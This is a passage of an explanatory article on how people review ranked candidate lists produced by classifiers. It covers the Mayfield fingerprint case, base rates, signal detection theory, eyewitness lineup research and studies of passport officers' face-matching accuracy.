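# How people choose from ranked automated flags, and the errors that follow in human review

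## What does a person who reviews ranked automated flags have to decide?

Many organisations use software to search collections that are too large for people to read. Police forces search fingerprint databases for the source of a trace and face databases for the person in a photograph. Passport offices search old applications for someone who already holds a passport under another name, and companies that run chatbots search conversations for users who want help with something forbidden. The software is usually a classifier, a program that rates how well each item fits a target or a category. In most of these settings, it marks some items for human review, and a person decides what they are. A marked item is called a flag, and the set of items the person receives, usually ranked by how well they fit, is called a candidate list.

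Psychologists and forensic scientists have studied how people judge such lists, mostly with eyewitnesses, fingerprint examiners and people who match faces. Understanding their findings requires knowing how an item gets onto a list and what the reviewer can then get wrong.

### From classifier to consequence

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people, and Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* describes what the FBI did with an image of the print. An examiner marked selected features so that IAFIS, the FBI's search system, could compare their arrangement with millions of stored prints. IAFIS scored each stored print for similarity and returned the 20 highest-scoring prints from the file of criminal arrests. The fourth was from the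 left index finger of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whose prints were on file because of a teenage arrest that did not lead to a conviction. The examiner compared the candidates with the Madrid print side by side, concluded that Mayfield had left it, and stopped comparing the others, as was standard practice.

A second examiner agreed. The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and arrested him in May. Spanish police then traced the print to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, and the FBI withdrew its identification. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, Mayfield had by then spent 14 days in custody, and he and his family received a formal apology.

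Reviews of automated flags follow the same steps. A classifier produces scores, a rule cuts off the low ones, the system ranks the rest, a person gives a verdict, and someone is affected by the result. The cut-off rule can change how many candidates the reviewer sees. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) describes two settings that shape the list in face searches: how many top matches to return, and how similar an image must be to appear. Slides by Grother, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, show the difference on one search whose eight best scores run from 3.142 down to 0.016. If the policy is to review up to eight candidates, the reviewer sees all of them. With a threshold of 3.0, the reviewer sees only one, because the second-highest score is 2.998.

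If the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, the list will be full whether or not the right person is in the database. A threshold on the match score can leave the list empty, but only if it is set high enough. In *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2026) measured how often a search for someone who wasn't in the database still returned at least one candidate. They found a high rate at the threshold the software's developers recommended, and attributed it to that threshold being permissive.

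Passport checks use the same process for faces. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) examines a system that compares an applicant's photograph with more than a million Australian passport images and returns the most similar ones. A passport officer decides whether any of them shows the applicant. If one does, under a different name, the application may be fraudulent, and specialist examiners take up the case.

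For the third example, suppose a company scores conversations with its chatbot for signs that the user wants help with fraud or hacking. Conversations above a threshold enter a queue, highest score first, and a reviewer reads each one and either clears it or acts against the account. Real procedures differ between companies. What reaches the queue depends heavily on how the company built its detector. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) compared two detectors, a word list and a moderation signal, on logged conversations, looking for abusive, sexual and coercive messages to the AI. Of the 31,755 user messages that the word list flagged, the moderation signal's harassment categories caught only about 10%. The word list picked up attempts to override the model's rules, which often contain nothing a content filter would detect as offensive. The number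 of flags in a queue is therefore a poor guide to the number of true cases in the traffic.

### One right item, or any number

A fingerprint list and a misuse queue can look identical on a screen and still pose different problems.

One finger left the Madrid print, so at most one candidate could be right. Choosing the fourth therefore meant rejecting the other nineteen, which is why the examiner could stop. White and colleagues' classification of answers fits this task. On a target-present list, which contains the right item, the reviewer can choose it (a hit), choose a wrong item (a misidentification), or say that the right item is absent (a miss). On a target-absent list, the only correct answer is "none of these", and any choice is a false alarm. The Office of the Inspector General calls the Mayfield error a misidentification, as most people would. Under White and colleagues' stricter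 definitions it was a false alarm, because Daoud's print was not in the database and the list was therefore target-absent.

It is also normal for a list not to contain the target, so a reviewer who expects a match in every list is mistaken. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, planted fingerprint lists in examiners' everyday work and left the matching print out of most of them, because most real searches find no match.

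In a misuse queue, the reviewer must decide yes or no on each item separately, because the verdict on one doesn't determine the verdict on another. Ten conversations may all be innocent or all guilty. The only possible errors are a false alarm, which here means marking an innocent item as guilty, and a miss, which means clearing a guilty one. A mental-health service offers a real example of such a queue, though not one about misuse. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a check in which a language model searched 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The model flagged 800, of which the service's own safety classifier had already caught 456. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed 80. Nothing in the set-up fixed that number in advance, and the clinicians could not have reached it by picking the conversation that fit best.

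### The evidence and the line across it

Psychologists describe yes-or-no decisions like these with signal detection theory, which *Beyond detection rate* sets out in its simplest form. Imagine a horizontal line on which conversations sit further right the more suspicious they look to the reviewer. Most innocent conversations lie towards the left and form a hill, and the guilty ones form a second hill further right. The hills overlap because a novelist's questions about poison may look more suspicious than a careful poisoner's.

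The reviewer has to decide how much evidence is enough to say yes to an item. This threshold is called the criterion. Guilty items above it are hits and those below it are misses, while innocent items above it are false alarms and those below it are correct rejections. Discriminability is how well the reviewer tells guilty items from innocent ones, wherever the criterion is set. It is measured as the distance between the distributions of evidence for guilty and innocent items, relative to their width. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that the criterion can move with the payoffs. A reviewer who fears letting a dangerous user go will require less evidence, and one who fears punishing the innocent will require more.

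Both quantities follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. The definitions in *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* are

d′ = z(H) − z(F) for discriminability, and

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2 for the criterion,

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Take a reviewer who says yes to 90% of guilty items and 10% of innocent ones. The two z-values are 1.28 and −1.28, so d′ is 2.56 and c is zero, a mark midway between the hills. If the same reviewer becomes strict enough to accept only 1% of innocent items, the hit rate falls to about 59%. Discriminability has not changed at all. The reviewer has bought fewer false alarms with more misses, and only something that moves the hills apart, such as better evidence or more skill, reduces both at once.

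When a list contains at most one correct match, each additional candidate gives the reviewer another chance to accept a wrong one. If a reviewer would wrongly accept any single innocent candidate 1% of the time, the chance of accepting at least one out of 20 independent innocent candidates is about 18%. The risk is higher with real candidates, because the software picked them for their resemblance to the target. Dror and Wertheim argue that searching a very large fingerprint database makes close lookalikes more likely, so examiners may need to require more similarity than they learned to require when comparing prints with those of a known suspect.

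### Few true cases among many flags

Discriminability and criterion don't include the base rate, which is the share of all items, flagged or not, that are true cases. Suppose a company screens 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are real misuse. Its classifier flags 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.5% of the innocent conversations.

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True misuse | 100 | 90 |
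| Innocent | 999,900 | about 5,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 5,090 |

Of about 5,090 flags, 90 are true, or about 1.8%. A flag is still strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds of guilt by 180 (the 90% detection rate divided by the 0.5% false-positive rate). But the odds started at 1 to 9,999, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 56. For half the flags to be true, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate from 0.5% to about 0.009%.

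When the base rate is higher, a larger share of the same classifier's flags are correct. In *Beyond Simulations*, clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations and found six with suicidal or self-injury content, a rate of 1%. If misuse were that common, about 65% of the flags from the classifier in the example would be correct. White and colleagues cite an estimate that about one in 400 passport applications is fraudulent, which is between the example's original base rate and 1%.

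If the reviewer from the previous section checked the original classifier's 90 true and 5,000 false flags, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, they would correctly condemn 81 users and wrongly condemn 500. About six in seven of the users facing a penalty would be innocent. With the stricter criterion, the reviewer would condemn 53 guilty and 50 innocent users, and clear 37 guilty users whom the classifier had caught. Even these figures probably overstate the reviewer's accuracy, because they assume that innocent conversations that fooled the classifier are no harder for a person to judge than any others.

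### What a rank adds

Ranking helps when true cases tend to score higher than false ones. A reviewer who has time for 200 of those 5,090 flags should then normally start with the highest scores. In fingerprint searches, true matches evidently do tend to score higher. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Background for the Office of the Inspector General's Analysis of Fingerprint Issues* gives FBI data in which the print that examiners identified had the top score over 80% of the time, and one of the top three over 90% of the time.

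The 80% figure covers only searches that ended in an identification, about 1,200 in the system's first years and a small fraction of all the searches run, so it doesn't mean that the top candidate in any given search has an 80% chance of being the right one. If, for illustration, one search in ten ended in an identification, the top candidate would be the identified print in about eight searches out of a hundred. "Identified" also means that an examiner judged the prints to match, and that judgment can be wrong. Mayfield's print, ranked fourth, counted as identified until the FBI withdrew the identification.

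A rank shows only that an item scored higher than the items below it. Every list has a top candidate, even a list made up entirely of innocent people. The score carries more information, but it measures similarity or suspicion and is not by itself a probability. To convert it into one, somebody has to check what share of past items with that score turned out to be true, and the result holds only while the base rate and the mix of cases stay roughly the same. IAFIS also computes its score from less than an examiner can see. For example, it leaves out the path a ridge takes between two marked points. The FBI Laboratory therefore does not use the score as a criterion for declaring a match.

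NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, face searches often ranked the correct face first, but with a score too low to distinguish true matches from false ones. A human then had to decide whether the faces matched. FBI examiners told the Inspector General's investigators that they look less at the top score than at the gap between it and the next. That is sensible, though a wide gap can also mean that the database contains one unusually good lookalike.

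Reviewers of ranked lists may make errors even when the software works as intended. They may use relative judgement, choosing the item that fits best compared with the others, when the task requires absolute judgement of each item against a fixed standard. They may also show confidence inflation, stating greater certainty without new evidence to justify it. And they usually work from suspect-only lists, which contain no fillers (items known to be innocent), so any choice incriminates someone and a wrong choice can't be immediately recognised as an error.

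## Does comparing items with one another make people choose when none is right?

The theory that comparing items leads people into wrong choices comes from research on police lineups. In a lineup, a witness looks at a suspect and several fillers, who are known to be innocent, and tries to identify the culprit. If the suspect is also innocent, the right answer is "none of them", but witnesses often choose someone anyway. In 1984 the psychologist Gary Wells offered an explanation that has since shaped research and police practice.

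Moreland (2015), in *Decision Processes in Eyewitness Identification*, quotes Wells's description of relative judgement as "reliance on choosing the person who most resembles the criminal". This often works when the culprit is in the lineup, because he tends to look most like the witness's memory of him. It always fails when he is absent, because somebody in the lineup resembles him more than the others do, and a witness who looks only for the closest match has no reason to reject everyone. Absolute judgement leaves "none of them" as a possible answer.

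Some witnesses sound as if they are comparing the photographs with one another. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), part of a handbook on scientific evidence for American judges, describes the case of Uriah Courtney, who was sentenced to life for a sexual assault and served eight years before DNA from the victim's clothing excluded him. When the victim first saw his photograph in a lineup, she told police that it was "most similar" but that she was "not sure". She and a passer-by had described a man with a goatee. Only two of the five fillers had any facial hair, and Courtney's goatee stood out most. The victim's words describe a comparison, but we can't tell from them whether she would have rejected Courtney's photograph if she had seen it alone.

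### What witnesses did when the culprit's photograph was gone

In *Eyewitness Identification Procedures*, an official review paper of the American Psychology-Law Society, Wells, Small and colleagues (1998) used the theory to justify several recommendations to police. They thought the best evidence for the theory was an experiment that Wells had published in 1993. Two hundred people witnessed a staged crime and were told that the culprit might or might not be in the lineup. Some then saw six photographs, including the culprit's. The rest saw only the other five photographs, a method known as removal without replacement.

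| Lineup member | 1 | 2 | 3 (culprit) | 4 | 5 | 6 | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit present | 3% | 13% | 54% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 21% |
| Culprit removed | 6% | 38% | – | 12% | 7% | 5% | 32% |

When the culprit's photograph was removed, the share of witnesses making no choice rose from 21% to 32%. It should have risen to 75% if the 54% who chose the culprit when he was present did so because they recognised him. The remaining 43 percentage points went to innocent people, including 25 to member 2, who was already the most popular wrong choice. If the two groups of witnesses were alike, about four in five of those who would have picked the culprit picked someone else when he wasn't there.

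Wells and colleagues added several other findings, but some are weaker evidence than they look. In a 1981 experiment by Malpass and Devine, 78% of witnesses chose someone from a lineup without the culprit when the experimenters had led them to think he was in it. A warning that he might be absent cut this to 33%, and 87% of warned witnesses still identified him when he was present. But the unwarned witnesses also had no "none of the above" option on their form, so part of the 78% may reflect the form rather than how they judged the faces.

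Wells had also shown some witnesses a lineup of only fillers before the real one. Those who rejected it were far less likely to make a false identification later. They may have been avoiding relative judgement, but they may also have had better memories or been more cautious. In a study by Dunning and Stern, people who said they had worked by elimination made more false identifications than people who said the face "just popped out at me". But a witness with a poor memory is likely both to need elimination and to be wrong, even if elimination itself does no harm.

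### Three rules for choosing

"Relative judgement" is a loose term, and much of the later argument turns on what it means. Let *B* be the strength of evidence for the item that fits best and *N* the strength for the next best. A person could then follow any of these rules:

- **Best match:** choose the item with strength *B*, whatever its value.
- **Best above criterion:** choose that item if *B* > *c*, where *c* is the criterion, and otherwise choose nothing.
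- **Best by a margin:** choose that item if *B* − *N* > *m*, where *m* is a fixed margin, and otherwise choose nothing.

Wells's original description of relative judgement corresponds to best match. Absolute judgement is usually formalised as best above criterion, although that rule also starts with finding the item that fits best. Best by a margin is relative in a different sense, because people using it compare items to decide whether to choose at all, and so can reject the whole list, which best match does not allow.

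The WITNESS model, a computer simulation of eyewitness decisions that Steven Clark published in 2003, includes the last two rules as special cases. As Moreland describes it, the model represents the culprit's face as a set of features and the witness's memory as a copy with errors in it. It calculates how well each lineup member matches the memory, and chooses the best one if

*w*ₐ*B* + *w*ᵣ(*B* − *N*) > *c*,

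where the weights *w*ₐ and *w*ᵣ add up to 1. If *w*ₐ is 1, the rule is best above criterion. If *w*ᵣ is 1, it is best by a margin. Anything in between is a mixture, which is probably closer to what people do.

To see what each rule does on a target-absent list, assume that the evidence for innocent items follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the items are independent. Wixted and Mickes (2014), in *A Signal-Detection-Based Diagnostic-Feature Model of Eyewitness Identification*, treat a fair lineup without the culprit in just this way, as a set of random draws from the innocent distribution. With a criterion of 2, a single innocent item passes with probability 2.3%. A list of *n* items is safe only if all of them fall short, so the chance that at least one passes is

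1 − Φ(2)ⁿ,

where Φ(2), about 0.977, is the share of the bell curve below 2. The table also shows the rule that requires a margin, with *m* set to 1.

| Items on the list | Best match | Best above criterion (*c* = 2) | Best by a margin (*m* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.3% | no next best |
| 8 | 100% | 17% | 17% |
| 20 | 100% | 37% | 11% |
| 100 | 100% | 90% | 5% |

The middle column shows that a reviewer who judges every item independently against the same demanding standard will still choose an item from nine out of ten target-absent lists of 100. Frequent choosing from such lists therefore does not prove relative judgement, and comparing choosing rates between short and long lists can mislead in the same way. To keep the chance of a false choice at 2.3%, the reviewer would have to raise the criterion from 2 to about 3.05 for a list of 20 and about 3.5 for a list of 100, and would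 then miss more of the right items.

Under these assumptions, requiring a margin has the opposite effect, and false choices fall as the list grows. The best matches on a longer list are closer together, so the best innocent item is less likely to beat the next by the required margin. On a list of eight, the two rules produce the same number of false choices, so that number alone cannot distinguish them. When the target is present, though, a reviewer who requires a margin will reject an excellent match if a lookalike is nearly as good. The decline in false choices also depends on the bell curve, which makes very strong innocent matches rare. If the database contains one person who looks remarkably like the target, the margin does not protect against choosing that person.

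### What the removal experiment can and cannot prove

Witnesses could produce the removal experiment's results without making relative judgements in Wells's sense. Suppose a witness uses the best above criterion rule, and both the culprit and member 2 exceed the criterion. The witness chooses the culprit because he fits better. Without the culprit's photograph, member 2 is the best item above the criterion, so the witness chooses member 2. McAdoo and Gronlund (2016), in *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition*, report that Clark and Gronlund used the WITNESS model in 2015 to fit Wells's 1993 results with an absolute rule.

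The simplest version of the absolute rule, in which the evidence for each face is independent and all witnesses share one criterion, doesn't fit the results. In the lineup without the culprit, 32% of witnesses found nobody good enough. Adding him reduced this to 21%, so under this version he must have fallen short of the criterion in 21/32 of cases, or 66%, and exceeded it in only about a third. But 54% of witnesses chose him. An absolute rule can account for the results only if something links the judgements of different faces. For example, witnesses may differ in how strict they are, so that some accept several faces and others accept none. WITNESS also links the judgements, because it compares every face with the same imperfect memory.

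A witness whose criterion is so low that someone always exceeds it will pick the closest match from every lineup. The best-match rule is therefore the best-above-criterion rule with a very low criterion, and no experiment that only counts choices could distinguish the two. Wixted and Mickes make a similar point when they argue that relative judgement theory is about where witnesses set their criterion. It explains why witnesses choose too often, but not why they would be any worse at telling the guilty from the innocent.

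Wells and colleagues also cite a finding that is harder to explain with an absolute rule. In another experiment from 1993, Wells, Rydell and Seelau varied how many members of a lineup without the culprit fitted his general description. Witnesses chose someone about equally often whether many members fitted or only one did. An absolute rule predicts more choices when many fit, because more of them could pass. When only one fitted, witnesses concentrated their choices on him and were more confident in choosing him. This pattern is what relative judgement predicts. It suggests that the surrounding items can influence both the choice and the confidence, although the experiment could have missed a difference in how often witnesses chose someone.

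### Does viewing items one at a time help, or only make people stricter?

If comparison is the problem, limiting it should help. In the usual simultaneous lineup, a witness sees all the faces together. In 1985 Lindsay and Wells tested the sequential lineup, in which the witness sees one person at a time and says yes or no before seeing the next. The witness can still compare each face with the earlier ones, but can't know whether a better match is coming.

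Lindsay and Wells found that the sequential lineup cut identifications of the innocent suspect from 43% to 17%, while identifications of the culprit fell only from 58% to 50%. This looked like a large gain for a small loss, and some American police forces and a few whole states switched to the sequential method.

The case for the change relied on a measure called the diagnosticity ratio, the rate of correct identifications divided by the rate of false ones. In the 1985 experiment, it was about 1.35 for simultaneous lineups and about 3 for sequential ones. The difficulty is that the ratio goes up whenever witnesses become stricter, even if they are no better at recognising anyone. Wixted and Mickes illustrate this with three witnesses who have the same ability and different criteria:

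| Criterion | Correct identifications | False identifications | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 66% | 34% | 1.9 |
| Neutral | 47% | 14% | 3.4 |
| Strict | 25% | 2% | 12.5 |

The strict witness has by far the best ratio but misses three out of four culprits. A police force could improve the ratio just as much without changing the lineup, by telling witnesses to choose only if they are very sure.

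The 1985 result seems to reflect more than a change of criterion. Applying the formulas for d′ and c from the previous section gives a d′ of about 0.4 for simultaneous lineups and 0.95 for sequential ones, and a criterion that rises from roughly 0 to 0.5. (The formulas are only approximate here because some witnesses choose a filler.) Witnesses who saw one face at a time were stricter in that experiment, but they also discriminated better. Later research didn't confirm the better discrimination. Meta-analyses found that sequential lineups reduce correct identifications as well as false ones. Moreland, who worked on the question with Clark and Gronlund, reports that the advantage shrank over 29 years of studies until it had largely disappeared. They attributed the decline partly to publication bias and partly to the use of the ratio.

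Simulations also raised doubts. In 2010, Goodsell, Gronlund and Carlson used WITNESS to model both kinds of lineup. The model produced a small sequential advantage when they set a high criterion for sequential lineups and a low one for simultaneous lineups. To get an advantage as large as the one found in 1985, they had to assume that witnesses switched from an absolute to a relative rule after rejecting several faces, and that they got better at comparing faces with their memory as the lineup went on. Moreland concludes that either the model is wrong or the large advantage was never real. The simulations can't establish which is true, but they show that the original explanation, taken literally, is not enough to produce the original result.

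A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is a better way to compare the two lineups. Researchers ask witnesses how confident they are, then calculate the rates of correct and false identifications, first for only the most confident witnesses and then with less confident ones added, until everyone who chose is included. They plot these pairs of rates as a curve for each type of lineup. If one curve lies above the other, witnesses using that lineup make more correct identifications at the same rate of false ones, however willing they are to choose. Mickes, Flowe and Wixted plotted these curves for three experiments in 2012. The curve for simultaneous lineups was higher in all three, although the difference was statistically significant in only one.

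Not everyone accepted the new measure. Wixted and Mickes (2015) describe a dispute between researchers who use ROC analysis and others who prefer a Bayesian approach based on the diagnosticity ratio, and they argue that only one side can be right. That seems too strong to me as a general claim about usefulness, since courts have to ask how much more likely a suspect is to be guilty once a witness has chosen that suspect, and the ratio bears on that question.

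The ratio is a poor guide to choosing a procedure, however, because it rises under any procedure when witnesses are stricter about making a choice. In 2014 a committee of the US National Research Council favored ROC analysis.

### How comparison could improve a judgement

Wixted and Mickes went further and argued that comparing faces helps. They call their explanation the diagnostic feature-detection hypothesis. Police usually pick suspects who fit the witness's description, so an innocent suspect will share the described features with the culprit. If the witness described a young man with dark hair and a beard, those features can't distinguish the innocent suspect from the culprit. A witness who sees all the faces together can notice that everyone has them, ignore them, and concentrate on features that differ, such as the eyes. A witness who sees one face alone may take the beard as a sign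 of guilt.

Carlson, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Lineup fairness*, set out numbers that make it possible to calculate the benefit. They suppose that a witness adds up the evidence from three features. Each feature of the guilty suspect contributes evidence with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.5. A feature that an innocent person shares with him contributes the same, and one that differs has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They measure discriminability with a relative of d′ that allows for unequal variances:

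dₐ = (μ_guilty − μ_innocent) / √[(σ²_guilty + σ²_innocent) / 2].

Suppose the innocent suspect shares the culprit's hair and beard but not his eyes. If the witness adds up all three features, the guilty total has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4.5, and the innocent total has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so dₐ is about 0.5. If the witness uses only the eyes, the means are 1 and 0, the variances are 1.5 and 1, and dₐ rises to about 0.9. The shared features add noise to both totals without helping to separate them.

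Comparison can help only if useful differences remain. Carlson and colleagues showed 100 students lineups of computer-generated faces that were identical except for one, two or three features. Accuracy was worst when the faces were most alike. The hypothesis predicts this, but so would almost any theory of recognition. The result therefore shows a limit on the benefit of comparison more than it supports the mechanism.

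A showup, which is a police lineup with only one person in it, provides a better test because it rules out comparison between faces. If absolute judgement made witnesses more accurate, showups should do well, but Wixted and Mickes point out that they seem to do worse than simultaneous lineups, even on the diagnosticity ratio. Supporters of relative judgement theory can reply that a showup is suggestive, because the witness infers that the police have caught the culprit. Fillers may also absorb wrong choices that would otherwise fall on the innocent suspect, which researchers call filler siphoning. Colloff and Wixted, in *Why are lineups better than showups*, tested this alternative and concluded that the advantage in discriminability came from comparing several faces, as the feature hypothesis predicts, rather than from siphoning.

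Moreland tested comparison in three experiments. Earlier WITNESS simulations had predicted that relative rules would do worse when the fillers resembled the suspect. In the first experiment, she told some witnesses to use an absolute rule and others to use a relative one, and the relative rule did slightly better. In the second, she changed only the fillers' positions. Witnesses were more accurate when the fillers next to the suspect were the ones most similar to him, which made them easy to compare, than when they were dissimilar. In the third, simultaneous lineups had a larger advantage over sequential ones when similar faces were next to each other. The second experiment is more convincing than the first, because people may not follow an instruction about how to decide, and it is hard to check whether they did.

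### Is choosing the closest match just guessing?

Some supporters of sequential lineups have argued that the extra correct identifications from simultaneous lineups are only lucky guesses. On this view, a witness who fails to recognise anyone picks the closest match, who is no more likely to be the culprit than anyone else. McAdoo and Gronlund tested this by asking people to rank faces. In their first experiment, 53 students studied 100 faces, half of them once and half three times. They then saw 100 sets of three faces, each containing one they had studied, and ranked the faces in each set from most to least likely to have been studied.

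If a student who failed to rank the right face first was then guessing, that face should come second or third equally often, no matter how many times the student had seen it. If some memory remained, the better-studied faces should come second more often. The better-studied faces came second 62% of the time, compared with 55% for faces seen once. In a second experiment, 115 students saw different photographs of the same people at study and test, as a witness effectively does. The difference was smaller, 61% compared with 57%, but still statistically significant.

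So answering "which is closest?" does draw on memory, and a closest match carries some information, but that doesn't make it safe to act on. The experiments didn't measure how often people choose when none of the faces is right, because every set contained a face the students had studied and they had to rank all three. McAdoo and Gronlund also note that a model with discrete memory states can fit similar results from an earlier experiment with words, and that some of their participants showed patterns that looked like guessing.

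Other modelling work suggests the same. In a doctoral thesis, McCormick (2022) rejected a model with discrete memory states and found that a signal detection model predicted lineup decisions well when it assumed that witnesses respond to the strongest match. Finding the strongest match requires comparison, even if the witness then holds that match to an absolute standard. It is still unclear how witnesses combine comparison with an absolute standard, and *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* (Yang, Burke and Healy, 2025) is one of the recent papers proposing new models.

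The National Academies' guide reviews more than 20 years of ROC studies and narrowly favors simultaneous lineups, finding a "small but consistent improvement in discriminability" when witnesses see the faces together. It adds that police forces using sequential lineups may not be getting the best performance from their witnesses. This finding is about accuracy rather than how witnesses decide, so it doesn't rule out part of Wells's theory. Seeing faces together may help people tell the guilty from the innocent (higher discriminability) and also make them more willing to choose someone (a lower criterion). On a target-absent list, the second effect can do more harm than the first does good.

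### When the evidence is in view

An eyewitness compares each face with a fading memory that nobody else can inspect, whereas fingerprint examiners and passport officers see the target on the screen beside the candidate. They can look again, list the differences, and ask a colleague to check them. One clear difference can rule out a candidate however well the rest fits, as long as it is real and not caused by a smudge or a bad camera angle.

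This weakens one of the reasons for relative judgement. McAdoo and Gronlund quote a later account by Wells, Steblay and Dysart, in which a witness who can't answer the hard question of whether someone is the culprit turns to the easier question of which person is the closest match. With a good image in view, the hard question is easier to answer, so there is less need to replace it. With a partial print or a blurred security camera frame, it may be almost as hard as it is for a witness, and the reviewer can still turn to the easier question of which candidate on the list is closest.

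Comparing candidates can also help an examiner learn which features are strong evidence, and then judge each candidate against the target rather than choose the closest. If six of 20 prints share an arrangement of ridges with the target, that arrangement is evidently not distinctive, and the examiner should give it little weight in any of them. This is the same process as diagnostic feature detection, except that the examiner doesn't work from memory. An examiner who stops at the first convincing candidate, as happened in the Mayfield case, doesn't get this information from the remaining candidates.

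The calculation above applies even when reviewers don't rely on memory. An innocent item passes because it happens to produce strong evidence, whether through a faulty memory, a poor image or a real resemblance. Looking longer can correct a mistake about what the image shows, but a real resemblance will remain. Even a careful reviewer with everything in view therefore needs a stricter criterion for a list of 100 than for a list of eight.

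The lineup experiments and the ranking task all tested memory, so their error rates don't apply to people who compare images side by side. It's also unclear from these studies whether such people gain as much from seeing the candidates together. Someone who remembers a face only vaguely may need the other faces to work out which features matter, while a trained examiner may already know which features are common.

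## How often do people err on lists that a machine has selected?

White and colleagues measured how often people err with the photographs in front of them, using lists like those that Australian passport officers check. In their first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists made from real passport photographs. For each applicant, face recognition software returned the eight most similar people from the passport database. On half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring candidate with a photograph from the applicant's own earlier passport. They shuffled the positions so that the students couldn't use the order as a clue, and asked them to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant wasn't on the list.

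The students gave the right answer for 45.1% of the lists when the applicants were adults in their forties, 41.1% when they were adolescents or young adults, and 39.0% when they were children. Picking at random from the nine possible answers would have given about 11%, so the students did get some information from the faces. But a student who answered "none of these" every time would have scored 50%.

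A score below 50% on this test means that people picked the right person from target-present lists less often than they picked somebody from target-absent ones. When the students picked someone, they were therefore more likely to be wrong than right, even though half the lists contained the target. They were still of some use, since rejecting every list would catch no fraud.

The test may have been somewhat harder than the real job. The researchers inserted the earlier photograph whether or not the software would have selected it, and in a benchmark test the same software put the right person in its top eight only about 90% of the time. Some of the inserted photographs were therefore probably poor likenesses that would not have reached a real list. The students also worked fast, spending about ten seconds on each list.

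### The errors that specialists avoid

In their second experiment, White and colleagues tested passport staff and gave everyone 180 lists, with at most 18 seconds for each. Facial review staff check candidate lists as one of many steps in approving an application and have little training in comparing faces. Facial examiners are specialists who analyse suspected frauds in detail, and some give evidence in court.

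| Group | People tested | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Facial review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The review staff, who use this software every day, did no better than people who had never seen it. The examiners did much better, but there were only seven of them, so the true average for such specialists could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 85%.

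Examiners mostly avoided choosing the wrong person. When the list did not include the right person, they picked someone 25 percentage points less often than the other groups. When it did, they picked a wrong person 20 points less often and the right one 18 points more often, but were just as likely as the other groups to say "none of these".

The examiners' advantage was in discriminability. Greater caution can't explain it, because caution would have reduced their hits, and White and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' criteria. They suggest that the examiners' expertise lies in detecting differences between faces, which would help them to reject a lookalike. It may not help much with recognising someone whose face has changed over ten years.

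The examiners in the second stage of review can clear many of the innocent people whom the review staff wrongly picked, but they never see the fraudulent applications that the staff let through.

### Does practice help?

The passport staff checked about 60 candidate lists a day on average, or some 13,000 in a year of 220 working days. The review staff had between two months and 26 years of experience in the job. White and colleagues found no relationship between years of service and accuracy in either group, which suggests that practice alone does little to improve accuracy. Among the review staff, longer service was weakly associated with worse performance, but the correlation of −0.25 wasn't statistically significant. A study of 24 people could miss a modest benefit of experience, but probably not a large one. Individual officers' scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

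An earlier experiment gave the same result for a simpler task. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers wrongly accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. They were no more accurate than students, and neither length of experience nor training predicted an officer's accuracy. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite similar findings for notaries and supermarket cashiers. They also mention an exception by Wirth and Carbon, who found that German passport officers outperformed novices but that those with longer service did worse, which might mean that the benefit of their initial training wore off.

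Practice probably teaches so little partly because officers get almost no feedback. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one application in 400 is fraudulent. At that rate, an officer who checks 60 lists a day will see a fraudulent application about once every seven working days. If the officer misses it, the applicant gets a passport and probably nobody finds out. In laboratory studies, people who are told whether each answer was right do improve at matching faces.

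Reviewers do better than untrained people on some tests. *Design and Implementation of Forensic Facial Identification Experts Test* (O'Toole, 2020) describes a difficult test that forensic laboratories took on site with their usual tools. Facial examiners, facial reviewers and super-recognisers (people with exceptional ability to recognise faces) all did better than students and fingerprint examiners, so expertise in comparing one kind of evidence evidently doesn't transfer to another. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) reports average error rates on this test of over 30% for students and under 10% for the professional groups.

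The two results needn't conflict, because the tasks differed. O'Toole's participants judged pairs of images and had time to measure and magnify them, whereas White's had 18 seconds for eight faces, or about two seconds a face. Reviewers' jobs also differ, and an officer who checks faces among many other things may have little in common with a reviewer at a forensic laboratory. The evidence better supports confidence in specialists than in experience. It is still unclear why the specialists are better. White and colleagues list natural ability, informal selection, feedback and working alongside other experts as possible causes, but they can't separate these with their data.

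### Why a large database makes the human task harder

People made fewer errors in older tests of the same kind. In 1999, Bruce and colleagues showed people a target and ten photographs, all taken on the same day in good conditions, and found an error rate of 30%. White and colleagues' participants saw only eight photographs per list but made errors on more than half of the lists.

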